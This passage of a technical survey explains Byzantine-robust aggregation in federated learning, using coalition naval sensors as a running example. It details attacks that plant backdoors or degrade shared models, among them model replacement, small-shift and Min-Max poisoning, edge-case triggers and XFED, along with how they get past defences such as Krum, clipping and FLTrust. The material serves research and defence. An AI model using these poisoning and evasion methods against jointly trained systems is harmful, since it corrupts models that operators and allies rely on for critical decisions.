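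The maximum size of such a shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$. In a model with ten parameters, it would be only about three times the normal variation. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi et al., 2018) showed that this weakness affected the existing robust rules. It argued that proofs of convergence were not enough, because an attacker could use such shifts to make training converge to a useless model.

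Their answer, Bulyan, works in two steps. The server first applies another robust rule, such as Krum, repeatedly, moving the chosen update into a selection each time until it has $n-2f$ of them. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it. For ten ships and one assumed liar, the server selects eight updates and averages six values for each parameter. If the false update with the 1.29 shift gets into the selection, the second step discards the shifted value because it is far from the median for that parameter, though the liar's other, harmless values may remain.

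Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f+3$, so it requires at least seven radars to tolerate one false radar. Suppose two honest radars join the original five, and the first step selects 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and the false 10. The server averages the three values closest to the median, 1.1. These are 1.1, 1.0 and either 0.9 or 1.3, which are equally far from the median. The result is 1.0 or 1.13, depending on how the server breaks the tie.

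Treating parameters separately doesn't fully remove the problem of size. An attacker can spread the change over every parameter, keeping each shift too small to stand out. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, without strong assumptions about the honest gradients, the error of coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Within a year of Bulyan's publication, researchers had built attacks from such small shifts.

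### How many of ten ships may lie

The rules tolerate quite different numbers of liars in a small federation.

| Rule | Condition | Liars among ten ships | Result for the five radars | Must the server assume a number of liars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No liars | 0 | 2.86 | No |
| Krum | $n > 2f+2$ | 3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | $n \geq 2f+1$ | 4 | 1.1 | No |
| Trimmed mean | $n \geq 2f+1$, with at least $f$ values removed at each end | 4 | 1.13 | Yes |
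| Geometric median | $n \geq 2f+1$ | 4 | 1.1 | No |
| Bulyan | $n \geq 4f+3$ | 1 | Needs seven radars | Yes |

Krum and Bulyan tolerate a smaller share of false updates in small federations. Blanchard and colleagues write in *Brief Announcement* that Krum can withstand false updates from up to half the nodes "asymptotically", meaning as their number grows. Krum can tolerate 48 ships sending false updates out of a hundred, but only three out of ten. Bulyan can tolerate 24 out of a hundred, but only one out of ten, because tolerating two requires at least eleven ships.

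The median's high limit does not make it the safest choice. With four liars among ten ships, the median stays within the range of honest values, but the liars can push it to the upper or lower end of that range for every parameter. No rule can remove the liars' influence entirely. Bareilles and colleagues showed that, with $f$ liars among $n$ ships, their worst-case ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every rule. For ten ships, it is at least 0.125 with one liar, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. With five, no rule can give any guarantee.

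The count also has to include every node that sends a harmful update, whatever the reason. If a ship's radar, camera and drone are separate nodes, capturing the ship adds three to the count. A decoy that deceives four radars produces as many harmful updates as the median can tolerate. A server that assumes a high count to be safe loses useful data in every round without an attack. If it removes the three highest and three lowest of ten values, it keeps only four.

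### The assumption that honest updates resemble each other

All these rules assume that honest updates form a cluster and harmful ones lie outside it. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that every honest node draws its examples at random from the same data, so that honest updates differ only by chance. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes this as an assumption shared by all the defences of the time. It suited the intended problem, a large company training one model on many machines, because the company can shuffle its data before handing them out, as Yin and colleagues did with the handwritten digits.

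A navy can't shuffle images among its cameras. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version by Blanchard and colleagues, lists "biases in local datasets" among the causes of Byzantine failure, along with software bugs and attackers. By that definition, the desert camera is a faulty node. In later work on heterogeneous data, a central objection to these rules was that they discard such honest outliers.

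The early rules also combined single gradients, which nodes calculate from the same shared model. In federated averaging, each node takes hundreds of steps on its own data before it reports, so honest updates can drift further apart. The proofs for single gradients don't necessarily hold for federated averaging.

### Which rules are still in use

Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Bulyan are still standard baselines in 2025 and 2026, and researchers usually have to show that a new defence outperforms some of them. *FedGraM* (2025) describes Bulyan among the existing methods, and *FedReFT* (2025) uses the geometric median as the basis for a new way of adapting models. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, includes Krum and Multi-Krum, and its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* defines Krum as a special case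 of Multi-Krum.

Plain averaging also remains in use. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as vulnerable to deceptive updates. The old rules remain a clear improvement against crude attacks. According to *SoK*, Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median and RFA are effective when dishonest participants send random noise or reverse the direction of their updates. Such updates are outliers, as the rules' designers expected false updates to be.

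## From 2018: Attacks that look like normal updates

From 2018, researchers built attacks that do serious damage with updates that lie fairly close to the honest ones. Some of these attacks work better against a robust rule than against a plain average. Most attackers in this research know the current shared model and the data on the nodes they have captured, and some can also see every honest update in the round.

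### Replacing the shared model

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor first has to get it past the averaging. If one node in ten trains its copy of the model to classify certain cars as birds, the server divides the resulting change by ten, and training on the other nodes soon erases what is left. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, overcame this by enlarging the update before sending it. Let $G$ be the parameters of the current shared model, $X$ those of a model that contains the backdoor, and $a$ the captured node's weight in the average. The node sends

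$$\frac{1}{a}\,(X - G).$$

The server multiplies this by $a$ and adds it to $G$, which gives $X$ plus the weighted updates of the honest nodes. Late in training those updates are small and largely cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement. In the earlier example, the captured drone had a weight of 0.1. To move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.60, it would report a change of 1.0 instead of 0.1. The tower and the radar would together add 0.024, so the parameter would end at 0.624. It would end closer to 0.60 as their updates shrank later in training.

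The attacker controls the captured node's data, training and outgoing parameters, but not the server or any honest node. Knowing $a$ exactly helps but isn't essential, since smaller factors also gave high attack success rates.

For their main image test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes of animals and vehicles, among 100 simulated nodes. Ten of them trained in each round. The backdoor needed no added trigger. It made the model classify cars as birds if they had green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall in the background. One captured node using model replacement in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% at once, without lowering accuracy on other images. Poisoning only the node's data had no such effect. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the nodes worked as well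 as data poisoning with 20%.

The backdoor faded over the following rounds, and it faded faster when the trigger was green cars than when it was striped walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that green cars were more like the images on honest nodes, so training on those nodes overwrote the backdoor sooner.

A server that can see individual updates could reject one that is ten times too large. To prevent this, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the false model on a combined loss,

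$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}},$$

where the first term measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor images, and the second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. Krum made the attack easier. It applies a single update without averaging, so the attacker doesn't need to enlarge anything and only has to stay close to the current model. In a test with 1,000 nodes, an attacker with a tiny fraction of them had a high probability of being chosen. The median does protect against replacement, but at a price. A model trained to predict the next word in a text reached 16.2% accuracy with median-based aggregation and 19.3% with averaging, although nobody was attacking it.

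*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a stronger attacker than planting a backdoor slowly over many rounds does.

### A single node in a coalition network

A few months later, research on military coalitions produced a targeted attack. The DAIS ITA programme studied how an adversary could corrupt a model that coalition members train together and then use for critical decisions. It worked with IBM in the United States and Britain, the US Army Research Laboratory and Princeton University. The programme rated the results at readiness level 3, which means a proof of concept on the usual nine-level scale.

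Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, gave their attacker exactly one node and no accomplices. The attacker can't see the other nodes' updates for the current round. The data are also spread evenly, so honest updates resemble each other and a false one should be easy to notice. The attacker looks for an update $\delta$ that minimises

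$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{own}} + \rho\,\lVert \delta - \bar{\delta}_{\text{prev}} \rVert.$$

The first term is small when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second is small when the model does well on the node's ordinary data. The third keeps the update close to $\bar{\delta}_{\text{prev}}$, the honest nodes' combined update in the previous round. Under plain averaging, a node can calculate that combined update from the change in the shared model and its own contribution.

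In the main experiment, ten nodes trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small grey images of clothing and shoes, and the attacker wanted the model to classify one sandal as a sneaker. Bhagoji and colleagues let the server check whether each node's model was accurate on test images and whether its update was a normal distance from the others. An attack that only enlarged the false update succeeded within a few rounds but failed the accuracy check every time. When the attacker's training objective also included terms for accuracy and distance, the false model came within 10 percentage points of the required accuracy in 10 of 15 rounds. A version that alternated between training toward the wrong label and making the update look normal passed both checks in almost every round.

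The attack also got past robust aggregation rules. Krum chose the false update in 26 of 40 rounds. With the coordinate-wise median, the shared model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, even though the attacker didn't enlarge the update. Bhagoji and colleagues explained that these rules are meant to prevent a useless model, whereas the attacker in their study wants a good model with one flaw.

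Data poisoning failed in the same setting. Even putting 1,000 copies of the sandal labeled "sneaker" on one node didn't change how the shared model classified it. In this experiment, an adversary would therefore have succeeded by capturing one camera, but not by only deceiving it.

The two groups criticised each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that model replacement is ineffective before the shared model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that the single-node attack changes the answer for one randomly picked image and that the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain the change. At sea, the single-image limitation matters more than the convergence problem because a patrol boat never produces the same image twice. An adversary would need a backdoor that responds to a feature of the boat, such as its paint or the shape of its mast.

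### Small shifts in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) turned the natural variation of honest updates against the server. Suppose the honest values for one parameter have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Every false node sends

$$\mu + z\sigma,$$

with $z$ small enough for the value to pass as honest. The attacker estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the data on the captured nodes and doesn't need to know which rule the server uses.

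The paper calculates $z$ for 50 nodes, 24 of them false. To control the median of a parameter, the attacker needs a majority of 26, so two honest nodes have to report values further out than the false ones. Two nodes are 4% of 50, and in a normal distribution, 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, so $z = 1.75$.

This slightly overstates what the attacker can do, because only 26 of the nodes are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one node rather than two. Requiring two of the 26 gives a $z$ of about 1.43. The experiments kept $z$ at or below 1.5 to allow for errors in the estimates.

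An attacker can shift updates less in a small federation. If three of ten ships send false updates, the attack needs three honest ships' updates to lie further from the mean than the false ones. The paper's formula then gives $z = 0.52$, or 0.18 if only the seven honest ships are counted.

Shifts of this size matter because they point the same way in every round. When all nodes shifted every parameter by half a standard deviation, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. In a more realistic test, 20% of 51 nodes shifted their values by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. Plain averaging, which includes no defense, did best because the honest nodes diluted the shift to a fifth of its size.

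Krum did worst because it favors updates that are close to others. Honest updates scatter around their average in different directions. If the model has $d$ parameters with the same $\sigma$, the squared distance between two honest updates is typically $2d\sigma^2$. The squared distance between a false update and an honest one is $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$, which is no larger if $z \le 1$. The false updates are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum therefore gives them the best scores and applies one of them without averaging it with other updates. Bulyan's first step has the same weakness and can raise the share of false updates from a quarter to almost half before the second step begins.

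The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 false nodes among 51 and shifts of 0.2 standard deviations, the attackers taught a digit classifier to read any image with a bright square in the corner as a 0. The attack success rate was 100% with the trimmed mean and Krum, 99.9% with Bulyan and 36.9% with plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point. Plain averaging resisted this attack best, but a single crude update can still ruin it.

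### Attacks built for a known rule

An operator may publish its aggregation rule so that partners trust the system, and allied navies would probably have to agree on one. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who knows it. Let $w$ be the shared model that the rule would produce without an attack and $w'$ the one it produces with the false updates. The vector $s$ contains a 1 for each parameter that would have risen in that round and a −1 for each that would have fallen. The attacker chooses the false updates to maximise

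$$s^{T}(w - w'),$$

which pushes every parameter as far as possible against the direction of honest training.

The five radars from the earlier example show how this works against a median. The honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the parameter should rise. A false value of 10 gave a median of 1.1, which still raises the parameter. A false value of 0.8 lowers the median to 1.0. If the radar that sent 1.3 is also compromised and both send 0.8, the median is 0.9, the lowest honest value, and the parameter rises more slowly. But honest values often lie on both sides of zero, and then the same attack can make the parameter fall when it should rise. Against Krum, the captured nodes send almost identical updates, so each has the close neighbours that Krum favours. The attacker moves these updates as far in the wrong direction as possible while Krum still selects one of them.

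Fang and colleagues simulated 100 nodes and treated 20 as captured, well below the 48 that Krum can tolerate in theory. They also favoured the defence by giving the server the exact number of captured nodes. The table shows the share of handwritten digits that the resulting neural network misclassified.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed labels | Attacker sees only captured nodes | Attacker sees all nodes |
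|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Against Krum, attackers gained almost nothing by spying on the honest nodes, because they could estimate the direction of training well enough from the captured nodes' own data. The proofs for these rules still hold, but they leave out constant factors, which can determine whether a classifier is useful.

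Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, tailored attacks to known rules as well, but they also found a general condition for staying hidden. Their Min-Max attack pushes a false update $V'$ as far as it can while

$$\max_i \lVert V' - V_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert,$$

so that it is never further from an honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A related attack, Min-Sum, limits the sum of the squared distances instead. The condition shows why heterogeneous data help an attacker. One honest desert camera among ten harbour cameras increases the right-hand side, and every false update may then move further.

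### Split triggers and rare objects

A server or an auditor might still find a backdoor by searching for its trigger. Xie and colleagues made this harder by splitting the trigger among several captured nodes, an approach that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes as a better use of the decentralised setting. Suppose the complete trigger is a pattern $T$ made of separate pieces,

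$$T = T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_m.$$

Each captured node trains on images that show only its own piece of the trigger and carry the false label. The shared model learns all the pieces and responds most strongly when they appear together. Training on one piece also changes each node's update less than training on the full trigger would. The attack got past RFA, which combines updates using a smoothed geometric median.

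Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, did without an added trigger and chose inputs that hardly anyone else has. They call a set of examples an edge case if every example $x$ in it satisfies

$$P(x) \le p$$

for a small $p$ above zero, where $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting $x$ in ordinary data. They left out inputs with a probability of exactly zero, because a detector can recognise something completely foreign more easily than something merely rare.

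Wang and colleagues compared an attacker who could only change a node's data with one who controlled its training and kept the false model within a set distance of the shared one. In one test, 200 nodes trained on CIFAR-10, which contains many aeroplanes but none in Southwest Airlines livery. The attacker labelled photographs of Southwest planes as trucks, mixed them with ordinary images and took part in one round out of ten. The attacker who controlled training got past Krum, Multi-Krum, RFA, a limit on the size of updates and the addition of weak random noise. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attacker who could only change data, but that attacker got past RFA and the size limit without altering any software. This success is a notable exception to the earlier failures of data poisoning.

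Krum blocked the attacker but also excluded some honest nodes. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest nodes some of the Southwest photographs with the correct label, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum selected their updates only occasionally, when several of these nodes took part in the same round. In another test, an honest node held 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum excluded both this node and the attacker, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes.

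Errors on rare objects matter more in surveillance than in a shopping app, because detecting those objects is often the reason for having the network. Thousands of fishing boats may sail past for every missile boat, so a missile boat is an edge case in the sense of the formula. If a captured node labels missile boats as ferries, few honest nodes have images that would correct the error, and overall accuracy may barely change. A rule such as Krum may also discard the update from the one honest tower that labelled a missile boat correctly.

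In the experiments, the attack weakened when honest nodes held correctly labelled examples of the rare object, although it remained fairly strong when they held half of those examples. Allies could therefore partly defend against it by distributing verified images of the vessels that matter most to them, but these are also the images they are least willing to share.

Backdoors can also be hard to find by inspecting the finished model. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a neural network contains a backdoor is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A defender may still find many backdoors in practice, because the proof concerns only the worst case.

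### Attackers who cannot talk to each other

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that most defences were designed for known attacks, and that an adversary who knew of a defence could get around it. Recent attacks have removed some of the attacker's practical difficulties. *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max both assume that the captured nodes pool their information and agree on a false update. A captured camera tower and patrol ship would need regular radio contact to do this, which the defender might notice.

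Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, showed that this contact is unnecessary. Each captured node knows only its own data and the shared models it has received. It calculates its honest update $\phi$ and sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}.$$

This is the honest update shortened by $\mu$, or reversed if $\mu$ exceeds its length. The compromised node estimates a suitable $\mu$ from how much the shared model has changed between past rounds, since late in training those changes are about as large as the differences between honest nodes. The compromised nodes act alike because they all run the same malicious software.

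Mouri and colleagues assumed that 20% of the nodes were captured. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the accuracy on handwritten digits, which was about 95% beforehand. FLAME, a 2022 defence, filters and clips updates and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one the server calculates from a small set of trusted data.

| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* |
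|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 5.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | not tested | 11.3 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | not tested | 7.4 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED outperforms the older attacks in almost all cases, but the attack by Fang and colleagues did more damage against the older median and trimmed-mean rules. Those rules also limited the damage from XFED far better than FLAME did. They were less effective on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, where XFED lowered accuracy by 26 points against the median and 51 against the trimmed mean.

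Captured nodes can also work alone without touching the training software. In *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each captured node trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on its own data and uses it to produce poisoned examples. Earlier generators made images that were too similar, which made the resulting updates easier to detect. Diffusion involves more randomness, so its images vary more. Sun and colleagues report that their method lowered accuracy more than existing attacks, with fewer statistical anomalies, and largely evaded the eleven defences they tested.

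A third group aimed at the region that a defence accepts. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, observe that every defence draws some boundary around acceptable updates. The boundary is hard if the server discards everything outside it, as Multi-Krum and the median do, and soft if the server gradually reduces an update's influence. In the simplest case, an update $V$ is inside if

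$$\cos(V, c) \ge \tau,$$

where $c$ is the centre of the honest updates, $\tau$ is a threshold and the cosine measures how closely two directions agree. The attacker uses the last shared update as an estimate of $c$ and picks false updates near the edge. Each one is acceptable by itself, but together they drag the centre away over many rounds, and the boundary moves with it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 1,000 nodes, a tenth of which took part in each of 2,000 rounds. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose to 88% with the geometric median, 72% with Bulyan, 69% with the trimmed mean, 38% with the median and 14% with Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, the error rate reached 90% for several rules, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. FLAME and RoseAgg, a defence from 2024, largely worked. Their error rates were below 2% on digits, and 18% and 20% on CIFAR-10.

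FLAME resisted one of the new attacks but failed against another, which may be partly due to differences between the experiments rather than the attacks. Both groups also ran Min-Max against FLAME on handwritten digits. Accuracy fell by 34 percentage points in the tests by Mouri and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues measured an error rate of 1%. The two groups used different neural networks, and Mouri and colleagues had every node take part in every round, as ten ships probably would.

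## From 2019: Limiting updates and testing them on trusted data

The stealthy attacks succeeded because the server could judge an update only by comparing it with the others. An attacker who stayed close to the honest nodes, or controlled enough nodes to make malicious updates look normal, could get those updates accepted. From 2019, researchers looked for checks that captured nodes could not influence. Some limited how much one node could change the model in a round, while others tested updates on data the server had reason to trust.

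### Clipping and noise

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, had the server choose a maximum length $M$ and replace each update $\Delta_k$ by

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}.$$

The server leaves any update shorter than $M$ unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length $M$ without changing their direction, a method known as clipping. It then averages the results and can add a little random noise to every parameter. In the five-radar example, a limit of 1.5 reduces the false value of 10 to 1.5, and the average falls from 2.86 to 1.16, close to the honest radars' average of 1.075. But if the false radar sends −10, the server clips it to −1.5 and the average is 0.56, about half the honest radars' average.

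Sun and colleagues tested clipping on digits written by 3,383 people. Each person was a node with about 100 images, and 30 nodes took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. It knew the limit $M$, so it trained a small backdoored update and scaled it up to length $M$. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and barely reduced accuracy. About 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor by itself but worked better with added noise.

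They offered no method for choosing the limit or the noise. Their own noise setting is uncertain because the text gives 0.025 as the variance and a figure gives it as the standard deviation, a sixfold difference in the size of the noise. They also conceded that a better attack might exist within the limit. The backdoor weakened when attackers held less than 1% of the nodes, but in a navy with ten ships, one captured ship is 10%.

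Other tests were less favourable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiments by Sun and colleagues and extended them to other data. It reports that, on Reddit comments, a limit of 10 still left attack success rates of 60% to 70%, and noise lowered them only slightly.

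Yue, Jin and colleagues point out in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) that limiting the size of updates assumes false updates are large. Backdoors tied to rare inputs can require only small updates. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tied a backdoor in a language model to rare words, so the attack had to change only the few parameters that represent them. Clipping that preserved ordinary accuracy barely reduced the backdoor's final success rate. *FTA* (2023) got past clipping on four image datasets with triggers that adapt to each image, which also need only a small change to the model.

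### Rejecting updates that raise the error

A server with some correctly labelled images can check what an update does to the model. Fang and colleagues proposed this as a defence against their own attacks. For each update, the server computes the new shared model once with it and once without it, and compares the two on held-out data:

$$\text{impact}_i = E_{\text{with } i} - E_{\text{without } i}.$$

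Here $E$ is either the share of wrong answers or the loss. The server removes the most harmful updates, as many as it believes there are attackers, and combines the rest with a robust rule.

In the test, 20 of 100 nodes sent false updates tailored to the rule, and the server held 100 labelled digits. The table shows the final model's error rate.

| Rule | No attack | Attack, no test | Rejection by error | Rejection by loss | Both |
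|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Rejection by loss removed the effect of the attack on the trimmed mean and the median. Rejection by error did little, and it made the median worse because the server threw out honest updates. One likely reason is that error on 100 images is too coarse a measure. A single update among 100 rarely changes any of the model's answers, whereas the loss also reflects small changes in its confidence. Krum remained vulnerable in every version because the false updates sent against it are nearly identical, so removing one usually lets Krum choose another.

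Fang and colleagues also noted a side effect that matters at sea. The shared model learns more slowly from new data because the server may mistake an update based on that data for an attack.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, used a small trusted dataset to set a direction. In each round the server trains the shared model on its own data, typically 100 examples, and obtains an update $g_0$. It gives each node's update $g_i$ a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero:

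$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right).$$

It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i TS_i}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Node | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
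|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tower | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Ship's radar | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Captured drone | (−30, 40) | 50 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The drone's update gets zero weight, and the result is (0.71, 0). A plain average would have been (−8.6, 14.2). An attacker who knows the rule can have the drone send (30, 40) instead, which gets a trust score of 0.6 and changes the result to (0.68, 0.24). The attacker can still shift the second parameter, for which the trusted data give no direction, but only with an update that moves the first parameter in the direction the trusted data support.

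Rescaling also lengthens short updates, as it did for the radar. Cao and colleagues reasoned that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of false updates.

The FLTrust paper reports tests on six datasets, with 20% of the nodes malicious. On CIFAR-10 photographs, FLTrust's error rate without an attack was 18%, compared with 16% for plain averaging. The paper also tests an attack designed specifically for FLTrust, which uses the optimisation method of Fang and colleagues and assumes that the attacker knows every honest update, the rule and the server's own update. Under this attack, the error rate was 20% with FLTrust, 58% with Krum, 69% with the trimmed mean and 82% with the median. Model replacement had an attack success rate of at most 3% against FLTrust on any dataset.

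The server's 100 trusted examples were not enough on their own. A model trained only on them misread 21% of the digits in one test, while FLTrust misread 5%. Including the server's update in the average with full trust produced an error rate of 94% under attack.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many nodes are malicious. But the proof assumes a simple loss function and that every node's data and the trusted data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a network with both a desert camera and a harbour camera. The bound also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples. With over a million parameters and 100 examples, it is too loose to be much use.

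Later results for FLTrust were much less impressive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, measured 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. When 10% of the nodes were malicious, accuracy fell to 56% with the small shifts from *A Little Is Enough* and to 53% with Min-Max. Cao and colleagues had tested neither attack, and they also used a different number of nodes and a different neural network. Raj and colleagues complain that differences in datasets and attack settings make defences hard to compare.

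### What a navy could use as trusted data

How well FLTrust works depends on whether the trusted examples resemble the data the nodes collect. Cao and colleagues tested this by filling part of the trusted set with a single class. The error rates below are for CIFAR-10, where each class normally has a 10% share.

| Share of trusted set from one class | No attack | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
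| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate imbalance did little harm. At 60%, the set was still almost good enough when there was no attack but nearly useless during one, so an operator who checked only the accuracy without an attack would not have noticed the weakness.

Cao and colleagues suggest hiring people to label some images of digits as trusted data. Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create clean data for word prediction. Labeling images from a border camera requires someone who knows what was in front of it. For vessels, the best labels would probably come from patrols that had stopped and inspected them. A navy could also sail its own ships past a radar on known courses, and have analysts compare echoes from other vessels with photographs taken at the same moment. Copying labels from AIS would be cheaper, but an adversary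 could falsify them by transmitting false AIS messages.

The enemy's newest vessel is the hardest to represent in a trusted dataset. There may be a few photographs of it and no radar echoes, and nobody can record a decoy before meeting it. Even known vessels can be missing from a small dataset. If one image in a thousand shows a missile boat, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. A navy could include such boats deliberately, and the table suggests that FLTrust would tolerate some over-representation. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends a small clean dataset with synthetic examples. This saves labelling, but a generator trained on known ships has no information about an unknown one.

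A trusted set also becomes outdated as crews repaint hulls and add antennas, and as replacement radars produce different images. When one honest ship meets a new type of vessel, its update may fit the old trusted images slightly worse, so the server may discard the most useful new evidence. Regular relabelling would help, but each revision gives an insider another chance to corrupt the set. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons its trusted set.

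Allies would also have to agree on what the trusted dataset contains. If a partner classifies armed coastguard cutters differently from the server's owner, its honest updates will be trusted less. Whoever runs the server also needs images that the others may not want to hand over.

Testing a model on clean images can easily miss a backdoor because the images lack its trigger. FLTrust limited model replacement by restricting the size and direction of updates rather than by detecting the backdoor.

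### Letting other nodes test the model

The nodes hold far more varied data than the server. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) had some nodes test each new shared model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. The data stays on the nodes. The method also needs only the combined model, so it works when the server can't see individual updates.

A validating node receives the new model and a series of earlier ones. For each class, it calculates how the errors changed from one model to the next. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier changes, the node votes to reject. When at least $q$ of $n$ validators do so, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

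A defender can't measure a backdoor directly, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Andreina and colleagues argued that planting one changes the model's errors on ordinary images, and that an attacker can't hide this change on data it has never seen. In their tests, no validator had any images with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a single attacker used model replacement to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With ten validators, a threshold of five votes and a history of 20 changes, the defense caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds. A server testing alone also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds.

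On a set of handwritten digits with 3,550 nodes, lengthening the history from ten changes to 20 cut the share of missed attacks from 100% to zero.

Validators can lie. A captured node may approve a poisoned model, or reject clean ones until training stops. Let $m$ validators be liars and let a share $\rho$ of the honest ones have good enough data to judge correctly. The threshold then has to satisfy

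$$m + (1-\rho)(n-m) < q \le \rho\,(n-m).$$

The left side counts the validators that might wrongly reject a clean model, and the right side counts those that will rightly reject a poisoned one. With ten validators, two of them dishonest, and $\rho = 0.8$, a threshold of four, five or six works. With three dishonest validators, only a threshold of five works, and with four, no threshold works.

The second difficulty is that $\rho$ depends on the backdoor. If the backdoor targets a rare type of boat and hardly affects the other classes, most harbour cameras may have no data that would reveal it. Andreina and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence and trained the backdoor to pass the same check on the attacker's own data. The nodes voting alone missed at most 11% of these attacks, and the server alone missed up to 33%. When the nodes and the server both voted, they missed none. These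 results are for attacks that replace the model abruptly. A backdoor that grows a little in each round would be harder to catch, because validators compare each change with recent ones.

Validation also takes bandwidth. A history of 20 changes involves 22 models, or about 146 megabytes for the image classifier of McMahan and colleagues. Nodes could store the earlier models, but a node that had been out of contact would need to download the models it had missed over a slow link.

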